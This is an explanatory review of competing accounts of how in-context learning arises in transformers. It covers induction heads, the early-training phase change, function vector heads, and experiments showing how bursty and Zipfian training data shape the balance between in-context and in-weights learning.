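# Competing explanations of how in-context learning emerges in transformers

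## What in-context learning is and what an explanation of it must cover

In-context learning is a neural network's use of information in its current input to do a task, or to predict better, while its weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the network has learned. Researchers study in-context learning mostly in transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. For example, a user might give a language model the line "morvel red, tasp blue, quindle red, tasp" to continue. The words are invented, so "tasp" cannot have appeared next to a colour in the training text, yet a reasonably capable model will put most of its probability on "blue". An explanation of in-context learning must cover both how a network with fixed weights can do this and how training on ordinary text produced such a network.

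*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines in-context learning as a network picking up new associations from its input alone and applying them, which fits this case closely. Other authors use the term more broadly, and this difference causes some of the disagreement described in later sections.

In-context learning drew wide attention with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, although its smaller predecessor GPT-2 had already shown some of the ability. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote solved examples of a task into the input, typically 10 to 100, then added one unsolved case and let the model continue the text. They did not change the model's weights for any task. In one demonstration, the input gave definitions of made-up words, and GPT-3 had to use each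 word in a sentence. The input defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence with the past tense "screeghed". The demonstration covers six words, and a person wrote the first answer, so it is more an illustration of the ability than a measurement.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next piece of text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that neither this objective nor the design of the transformer was aimed at in-context learning. Earlier researchers had deliberately produced similar behaviour by training models on sequences in which the pairing of items and labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that a model had to rely on the examples in the current sequence. Ordinary text is not written for that purpose, so the ability in language models seemed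 to need an explanation.

What the examples in a prompt contribute is also unclear. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that the examples help here because they show that the answer is exactly one word, which is information about the test's format and hardly a new skill. They left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises tasks it saw in training, and thought the answer probably varies from task to task. Translation must be learned in training, whereas the use of invented words looks more like something learned from the prompt.

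### Two measurements, and a contrast

Two quantities go by the name of in-context learning. One is accuracy on a task after a few examples, as in the GPT-3 tests. The other is the fall in prediction error along the input: a model predicts words late in a document better than words near the beginning, because it has more text to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe accuracy after a few examples as a close-up view of particular tasks and the falling error as a view of the whole. They chose the latter for their own work and reduced it to one number:

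$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50},$$

averaged over many texts. A token is the unit in which the model reads text, a word or a fragment of one, and the loss is a measure of prediction error, defined below. A model that benefits from context has a negative score, and a more negative score means a larger benefit. The positions 50 and 500 were a somewhat arbitrary choice, and according to Olsson and colleagues other positions lead to the same conclusions.

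The score is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a task, but its inventors concede that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model's loss may fall because the text repeats a name, because the topic has become clear, or because the text contains a list of solved problems, and the score combines all of these effects. Because it measures only the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, it also does not change when a model improves equally at both. A finding about the score therefore does not necessarily apply to accuracy on invented labels, or vice versa, even if the two tend to be correlated.

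Both measurements contrast with in-weights learning, in which a model answers from associations stored in its weights during training, without using the examples in the input. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text because a model may complete a sentence correctly from memory, context or a mixture of both. Stephanie Chan and colleagues separated them using sequences of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a final image that the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In many of the sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the eight, in different people's handwriting. The network could label the final image in these sequences by recalling the label from earlier training or by finding the matching character in the input and copying its label. Both methods give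 the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used.

To tell the strategies apart, the experimenters tested the trained network on characters it had not seen in training. Each sequence contained four labeled examples of each of two characters, and the experimenters reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence. The network could not have memorized these labels, so accuracy above one half indicates in-context learning. In the reverse test, the final character was familiar and kept its usual label but did not appear among the eight examples. The network can then get the label only from its weights, and a random guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

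A different group, led by Bryan Chan, put the contrast into a formula. In their simplified model, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, write the prediction for an input $\tilde{x}$, made up of the examples and a final query $x$, as

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde{x}))\, h(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $g$ is the in-weights predictor, which takes only the query as input and works like a lookup table with one entry per item. The in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the input, giving more weight to the labels of items that resemble the query. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture and can vary by input. For "tasp" the table has no useful entry, so a sensible $\alpha$ is close to 0. If the correct label is missing from the input, $h$ has no correct label to copy, so $\alpha$ should be close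 to 1. No one can point to a part of a real transformer that sets $\alpha$, but the formula shows that one network can contain both strategies.

### How a transformer reads its input

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest GPT-3 model uses 12,288 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in that model). After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

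*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each layer of a transformer computes an update and adds it to the vectors it receives. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. It works as a shared channel because a later layer can read what a much earlier layer wrote. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after any layer is the original token vector plus all the updates so far, which is why researchers can try to credit parts of a prediction to particular components.

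Two kinds of component produce the updates. Multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately and often seem to be where the network retrieves stored facts. Attention heads move information between positions, which in-context learning requires because the answer to "tasp" is several tokens back.

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value what it passes on if a match occurs. At position $t$, the head compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every position $s$ up to and including its own, and converts the results into weights:

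$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The constant $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1. For three positions with scaled scores of 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so a moderately higher score gives one position nearly all the influence. The head then averages the values using these weights and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$, which brings in information from earlier positions.

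In the example with invented words, if each word is one token, a head at the final "tasp" would have to read from the position of "blue". But the vector at "blue" initially contains nothing about the word before it, so an earlier head must first write that information there. Two heads that work together in this way form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. The head that does the final reading is called an induction head.

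### Training and belief updating

During training, the network predicts each next token in a large body of text, and the loss records how badly it did. For a single token the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. A computer works out in which direction the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step the other way,

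$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a batch of text and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times. The loss does not always fall evenly. It can stay almost level for a long stretch, a plateau, and then drop quickly, and such drops often coincide with the appearance of a new ability.

All of this stops when training ends, and in-context learning takes place afterwards, in the forward pass, the single run from input to prediction. Brown and colleagues describe training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop within each sequence. The distinction matters because, according to one account below, the forward pass imitates gradient descent on the examples in the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed.

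Several explanations also rely on Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, train transformers on a classic problem of this type, in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn of unknown composition and must predict the next. In a simplified version there are two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and a coin toss decides between them. The prior is 0.5 for each urn, and the chance of red on the first draw is also 0.5. If the first ball is red, the posterior for the mostly red urn is

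$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8,$$

and the chance that the next ball is red becomes $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. After a second red ball the chance rises to about 0.76. This last kind of number, a prediction averaged over hypotheses with their posterior probabilities as weights, is the posterior predictive.

If the first three balls are all red, the loss on them is 0.69, 0.39 and 0.27. The loss falls along the sequence although the rule and the prior never change. This is in-context learning in the sense of falling loss, and it shows that a model with fixed weights could in principle do it. The weights could encode the prior and the updating rule, and the model could compute the posterior afresh from each input. The example leaves open whether trained transformers actually work this way.

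### Four questions

Someone who sets out to explain in-context learning may want to know any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

One way to explain in-context learning is to identify the function the trained network computes, which researchers do by comparing its outputs with those of a known formula over many inputs. A match does not directly show how the network works inside, since different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. The Bayesian account is an explanation of this type, although Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, began by asking why a model trained on ordinary documents, which are not lists of solved problems, can use such lists. They noted that documents keep to a topic over long stretches, and proposed that the model infers what the examples in a prompt have in common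 as it would infer a document's topic.

The gradient-descent account also began from the function. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), traces it partly to von Oswald and colleagues, who examined how a transformer might define a loss on the examples in its input and use the gradients of that loss within the forward pass. Much of this work uses small numerical problems such as fitting a line, where a researcher can calculate exactly what a given learning algorithm would predict. The work soon turned to mechanism as well, because claiming that the network runs an algorithm raises the question of which layers carry out its steps.

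One question is which circuit in the network performs in-context learning. Researchers look for evidence inside the network by reading the attention weights, or by disabling a head and checking whether the ability gets worse. Olsson and colleagues started from this question, aiming to reverse-engineer language models piece by piece, and proposed induction heads as the answer.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues started by asking which training data favour in-context learning. They held the task format fixed and trained networks on data with different statistical properties, including burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters. Such an experiment can show that a property of the data matters even if we don't know which circuit in the network performs in-context learning.

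An explanation of in-context learning must cover when in training the ability appears and whether it lasts. Researchers study this by saving copies of a network at many stages of training and testing each one. Olsson and colleagues used such copies to look for when induction heads form. The question became more pressing when experimenters found that in-context learning can fade with further training, which researchers call transience. Bryan Chan and colleagues set out to explain both the appearance and the loss by how often items recur in the data.

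Wurgaft and colleagues sort earlier work in nearly the same way, into accounts of what strategy a model follows, how it implements that strategy, and under which data and training conditions it uses it. They add the question of why a network learns these strategies and not others. A network that memorises its training tasks almost always reaches a lower training loss than one with a general method, yet networks often learn the general method, and some learn it first and later lose it.

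## Induction heads and the abrupt change early in language-model training

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. Experiments published since 2025 have narrowed this claim, though Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

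### The circuit on a short repeated sequence

Suppose the input is "morvel tasp quindle morvel", where each invented word is a single token. If the sequence is repeating, the next token is "tasp". The circuit predicts this in two layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies the token there into the residual stream. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

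| Position | Its own token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | morvel | nothing (no earlier token) |
| 2 | tasp | morvel |
| 3 | quindle | tasp |
| 4 | morvel | quindle |

At position 4, the induction head in the second layer forms a query that encodes the current token, "morvel". Its keys encode the right-hand column of the table, so only the key at position 2 matches the query, and nearly all the attention goes there. The value at position 2 encodes that position's own token, "tasp", and the head's output raises the probability of "tasp" as the next token. If "tasp" does come next, the head at position 5 attends to position 3 in the same way and raises the probability of "quindle", so the circuit can repeat a whole passage.

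A head that compared tokens directly would match the final "morvel" with the earlier "morvel" at position 1 and copy the wrong word. A head in the first layer cannot avoid this, because its attention scores depend only on the tokens at the two positions it compares, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads. The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, unlike a stored table of common word pairs.

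Many real heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism that produces the same result, in which the first head passes on the position of the earlier "morvel" and the induction head attends to the position after it. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the simple description on two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss survived. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token preserved about 65%, and including matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

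### Recognising an induction head

Tracing a circuit through the weights is impractical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head could seem to pass by attending to words that are likely to come soon.

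The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the correct position. For $n$ random tokens followed by one exact copy, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{n+i,\;i+1},$$

where $a_{t,s}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $s$. Position $n+i$ holds the same token as position $i$, so the token to copy stands at $i+1$. A head that always attends there scores 1. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens and four copies. In eight small open models examined in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest scores on a test of this kind ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

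### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, some with multi-layer perceptrons and some without, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model during training. The full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion weights, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each.

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score changed abruptly. Before the change, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50, and afterwards it was about 0.4 below. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, somewhat earlier in the small models, and the score then stayed level. For the large models,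 this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The loss curve also had a small bump, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Most new abilities change the curve too little to see because it averages over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change.

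Predictions of single tokens changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". This new mistake is useful evidence of copying, since a general improvement in the model would not produce it.

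Puzzlingly, the score settled at about 0.4 in all these models, from those with two layers to one with 13 billion weights. Larger models do predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score does not capture most of it.

### Moving the change and removing the heads

To go beyond observation, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the altered design, the key at position $j$ is a mixture of the ordinary keys at that position and the one before:

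$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ separately for each head, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", a head can match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the phase change, the change should now appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones, and it did both. However, the experiment covered only one-layer and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues conclude from it that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in the score, but a larger model could have further mechanisms.

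Olsson and colleagues also removed (ablated) individual heads from trained models. For each head, they ran the model once and recorded the attention patterns of all its heads. They then ran it again with that head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns kept fixed, so that later heads still read from the same positions. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing other heads one at a time usually increased the measured benefit from context. They suggest that a damaged model predicts fewer tokens by other means, which leaves more tokens that context can help predict.

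The ablations are harder to interpret in models with multi-layer perceptrons, because a head's contribution can pass through later perceptrons, and removing the head can disrupt them even if the head had no real role in the task. There are no ablations for the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model.

The argument for large models rests partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the test on random tokens and also do more abstract matching. During translation, one of these heads attends to the word in the other language that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Another works on lists in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair. When the number is due, the head places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines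 of the same type, although the words differ. Attention spread evenly over the four types would give about 25%. Olsson and colleagues think that such heads apply the matching rule to representations of meaning, so they match similar things where simpler heads match identical tokens. They could not trace the circuits that would confirm this.

They graded each line of evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and that they contribute most of it:

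| Line of evidence | Small attention-only models: some | Small attention-only models: most | Large models: some | Large models: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | medium | medium | weak | weak |
| Ablation | strong | strong | none | none |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | none | none | plausibility | plausibility |
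| Known mechanism | strong | weak | medium | none |
| Similarity of small and large models | none | none | analogy | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

The paper's bold claim is about large models, where its evidence is weakest. It reports no experiment that removes an induction head from a large model and measures the result.

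### Whether coincidence in time shows cause

In dozens of models, induction heads form abruptly at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves. This is unlikely to be chance, so the two changes are almost certainly connected, but induction heads need not be the cause of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the phase change is the point at which a network learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one result, and other combined heads that form at the same time could be responsible for much of the in-context learning.

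The smeared-key experiment counts against this explanation for small models. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, yet it went through the phase change once its heads could match on the preceding token. The explanation remains open for large models, which have many more heads and so have room for circuits that would not fit in a small model. Few copies of the large models were saved during training, so two changes that happened at quite different times may fall between the same pair of copies. The score stays level after the phase change, but the mechanism may still have changed, since further reductions in loss become harder as a model improves and may require new circuits.

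A more direct test is to train a model without rewarding it for copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a method for this called HAPAX, which omits the training loss on every token that an induction circuit could predict, so training favors such circuits much less. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, copied much less, and did not show the characteristic phase change. They could still learn abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the input, from a few examples.

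The model could still do abstractive tasks without the phase change, which suggests that the phase change is not a necessary step towards them. The experiment does not show that a model can do these tasks without any induction heads, because some still formed. The result is consistent with induction heads explaining copying, because copying declined along with the heads.

### Why the change is abrupt

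Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads in each layer, on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label. One of the characters then appeared again, and the network had to label it. They drew the labels at random from a set of five for every sequence, so remembering a character's label from earlier sequences did not help.

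The network's accuracy first levelled off at about 50%. It had learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the sequence, but not to identify which one belonged to the final character. Then the loss fell abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Induction heads formed during this drop in loss. The network also performed well on characters it had never seen.

Saved copies of a network show only what changed together, so Singh and colleagues intervened during training. Their method, called clamping, fixes one part of the computation so that it works perfectly from the start, while gradient descent trains the rest. For example, if they force a second-layer head to attend to the correct label in every sequence, the network only has to learn to turn that label into an output.

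The loss fell along a smooth exponential curve from the start when attention was fixed in this way. The plateau and the sudden drop remained when the experimenters fixed only the attention of a previous-token head. When they fixed everything the first layer contributes to matching, the drop took about 75,000 training iterations, compared with about 200,000 in normal training, but it was still abrupt. The curve became mostly smooth when they fixed both the first layer and the copying of the label.

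From these comparisons, they divide the circuit into three sub-circuits:

- the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward;
- the match between the induction head's query and the correct key;
- the copying of the attended label to the output.

Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often took copying to be easy.

Singh and colleagues use a toy model to explain why several parts that must be learned together produce a plateau followed by a drop. The model has three vectors $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, and its loss depends on their product:

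$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2.$$

The starred values are the targets. The essential point is already visible if each vector is a single number with target 1. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc,$$

and changes $b$ and $c$ in the same manner. If all three start at 0.01, the factor $bc$ is 0.0001 and $a$ hardly moves. The numbers need about 98 units of time to reach 0.5, during which the loss declines only from 0.50 to 0.38. They need only another 1.4 units to reach 0.9, and in that time the loss falls to 0.04. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, the rate becomes $1-a$, and $a$ climbs from 0.01 to 0.9 in about 2.3 units with no plateau.

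The induction circuit has the same structure. The head must attend to the right place and copy the label there, and neither ability is of much use without the other. Each part therefore receives a weak training signal until the others have begun to work. In the toy model, the loss has a saddle point where all three vectors are zero. The gradient vanishes there, but the loss falls in some directions. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in such a direction reduces the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$ with three components, and to $\varepsilon^2$ with two. A circuit with more parts should therefore have a longer plateau.

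The division into sub-circuits also explains some effects of the training data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of the match, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the drop. The timing also depends on the data when models train on ordinary text, particularly on how the text repeats. Singh and colleagues studied only the small network, so it is still an inference that the phase change in a language model has the same three parts.

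They also ablated heads in the trained network. Accuracy stayed around 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they removed every second-layer head except that one. Several heads were doing the same job, so the others could make up for the loss of any one. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered much.

Redundancy of this kind may explain the mixed results in language models. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the single strongest induction head clearly worsened the completion of copied sequences in one small open model, had a less clear effect in two others, and had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 models. Removing the multi-layer perceptron in the same layer had an equal or larger effect. The experiment supports a causal role for induction heads in copying, which is close to what defines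 them. It does not show that they matter more than the perceptrons or that they cause other kinds of in-context learning.

### Function vector heads

The main challenge to the induction-head account comes from tasks that copying cannot solve. For example, the correct continuation of "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" is "late", which does not appear in the prompt. The model has to recognise that the examples are opposites and then produce the opposite of "early".

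Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found at about the same time that certain attention heads, called function vector heads, carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

To find them, a researcher first averages each head's output over many correct prompts for one task. The researcher then shuffles the answers, so that a prompt might read "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", and runs the model twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by the average. The head's score is the gain in the correct answer:

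$$p(\text{late} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - p(\text{late} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

A large gain means that the head's output contains information about the task that the shuffled prompt no longer provides.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In each model, it took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function vector scores. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. A typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function vector score.

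They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In the first round, removing induction heads or function vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads hurt it most. However, the induction and function vector scores are related, so a list of top induction heads will include some heads that also carry task information.

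In the second round, when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, accuracy in models above one billion weights fell about as much as it did after removing random heads. When they removed function vector heads but kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. This difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, so a study limited to small models could easily have missed the difference.

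For seven of the models, Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight copies saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on the tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, then kept rising gradually, as the function vector scores did. Many heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

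Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about this pattern. They favour the first, that induction heads are an early form from which a network develops the more effective function vector heads. This explains the order of events and why the change goes only one way, but not why some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training. The second is that the heads that seem to change combine induction with some other function. This would explain why the two scores are related, but it also suggests that function vector heads without induction behaviour should matter little, when in fact removing them did substantial damage.

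Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training. HAPAX comes close to this test by weakening the incentive to form induction heads, and its models still learned abstractive tasks. This makes it less likely that a network needs strong induction heads before it can develop the other mechanism, though the remaining weak ones might be enough to start the process.

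### How definitions decide part of the dispute

Olsson and colleagues based their claim on how much loss falls along the input, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mostly measured accuracy after a few examples. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using loss, the ranking of induction heads and function vector heads reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. In these models, removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads.

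The reversal makes sense because ordinary documents repeat names and phrases, and a head that copies their continuations lowers the loss late in the text. Few documents consist of ten solved examples and an unsolved one, so a mechanism that identifies a task from such a list has little effect on the average loss. Someone who defines in-context learning as the fall in loss can therefore accept both sets of results and still regard induction heads as important. For few-shot prompts, the kind that made GPT-3 famous, the ablations suggest that function vector heads matter more in all but the smallest models.

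The comparison also depends on which heads count as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues include every head that passes the test on random tokens, and they relied on heads that also show more abstract behaviour to extend their claim to large models. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads in their decisive experiment, they left intact any that were also among the top function vector heads. The heads they ablated were therefore closer to pure copying, and one would not expect pure copying to produce "late" from a list of opposites.

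The two scores also measure different things. The induction score measures where a head attends on random text. The function vector score measures how much a head's output helps the model answer in tasks with examples, which is nearly what the ablation measures. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and ran the ablations on others, so the result is not simply an artefact of choosing heads on the test tasks. Still, heads chosen for their effect on one set of tasks have an advantage on another set over heads chosen for their attention pattern. The experiment shows that the larger models do not need copying heads for few-shot accuracy. It provides less evidence about how function vector heads work out the task from the examples, and some may use the kind of abstract matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

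## Bursty and skewed training data: experiments with handwritten characters

An induction head lowers the training loss only if the training data contain repetitions that the network cannot predict more easily in some other way. The circuit alone therefore does not explain why training on ordinary text produces in-context learning. Stephanie Chan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the statistics of text. Words come in bursts. For example, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that the word "burstiness" occurs several times in that paper but not at all in most other writing. Word frequencies are also very skewed, and many words have several meanings. A typical image-classification data set has none of these properties, since it shows every class about equally often and with one fixed label. To find out which properties matter,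 Chan and colleagues built sequences of images in which they could vary each property.

### The four kinds of sequence

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a final query. The training loss counted only the prediction of the query's label. The network was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 weights.

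In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight pairs, and so does a second character. Without the second character, the network could succeed by giving the most common label in the input. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are random draws, so the query's character is almost never among the eight and the network has to know its label from earlier training. In the examples below, letters stand for characters and the labels are invented:

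| Sequence | Eight labelled images | Query | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty, training | K 31, P 7, K 31, R 940, P 7, K 31, T 212, P 7 | K | 31 |
| Non-bursty, training | C 1188, M 56, R 940, W 603, F 19, T 212, H 1501, Z 377 | P | 7 |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0, Y 1 | Y | 1 |
| In-weights test | M 56, H 1501, T 212, C 1188, F 19, W 603, Z 377, R 940 | K | 31 |

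X and Y are new to the network. In this test, the experimenters compared only its outputs for labels 0 and 1. Both labels belonged to other characters during training, so the network has to override those associations, which makes the test slightly harder.

### What each change to the data did

Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. In some runs, the network relied on the context early in training and shifted towards memory later.

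The other experiments kept the share of bursty sequences at 90%. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each character then appears one sixteenth as often, but this does not fully explain the change, because the network with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise them even after the same number of exposures per character. Rotating and mirroring the images produced 12,800 classes and pushed the balance further towards in-context learning. Part of this effect may arise because some characters look the same after a rotation, so one shape could have several labels. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough on its own for in-context learning.

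Giving each character several possible labels also helped. The experimenters picked one of them at random for each sequence and kept it throughout. If a character has four equally likely labels, a network that relies on memory cannot get its loss below $\log 4 = 1.39$, while a network that reads the label from a bursty sequence can get close to zero.

In-context learning tended to increase as the images within a class became more varied, which surprised the experimenters. At one extreme, each class was a single image. The experimenters then added random noise to the pixels, and at the other extreme they used all 20 people's drawings. More variation made it harder to match the query with the examples, but it hindered memorising even more.

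Across these experiments, the network did only slightly better on in-context tests that used characters from training, with reassigned labels, than on tests that used new characters. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that in-context learning only draws on examples seen in training.

All of these changes favoured one kind of learning at the expense of the other, or at least were not shown to help both. The exception was a skewed distribution of classes. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of the class with rank $x$ is

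$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{s}},$$

where the exponent $s$ sets the skew. Chan and colleagues used 12,800 classes and averaged accuracy over the last 100,000 of 500,000 training steps. The shares in this table follow from the formula:

| Exponent | Ten most common classes | All other classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.08% of draws | 99.92% | high | none |
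| 1 | 29% | 71% | high | high |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | lost | below its peak |

In-weights learning declines again at an exponent of 3 because three classes make up 97% of the data and the rest of the top ten rarely appear in training. For classes outside the top ten, in-weights accuracy stayed at chance at every exponent. A network trained with an exponent of 1 is therefore capable of both in-context and in-weights learning, but its in-weights learning is limited to common characters.

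When the experimenters counted all possible labels in the in-context test, not only 0 and 1, the network trained with an exponent of 1 did relatively worse, though still better than chance. It answered with a label from the input less often. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a network can process a sequence in both ways without clearly favouring either answer. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the match could be a coincidence, since the best value may differ under other training conditions.

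### Why one kind of learning usually displaces the other

Once a network can answer bursty sequences from either memory or context, its loss on them is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the other method. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) suggests that the two solutions develop independently and at different speeds until the loss is close to zero. More classes and more variation slow memorisation, while more examples of the query's class speed up in-context learning.

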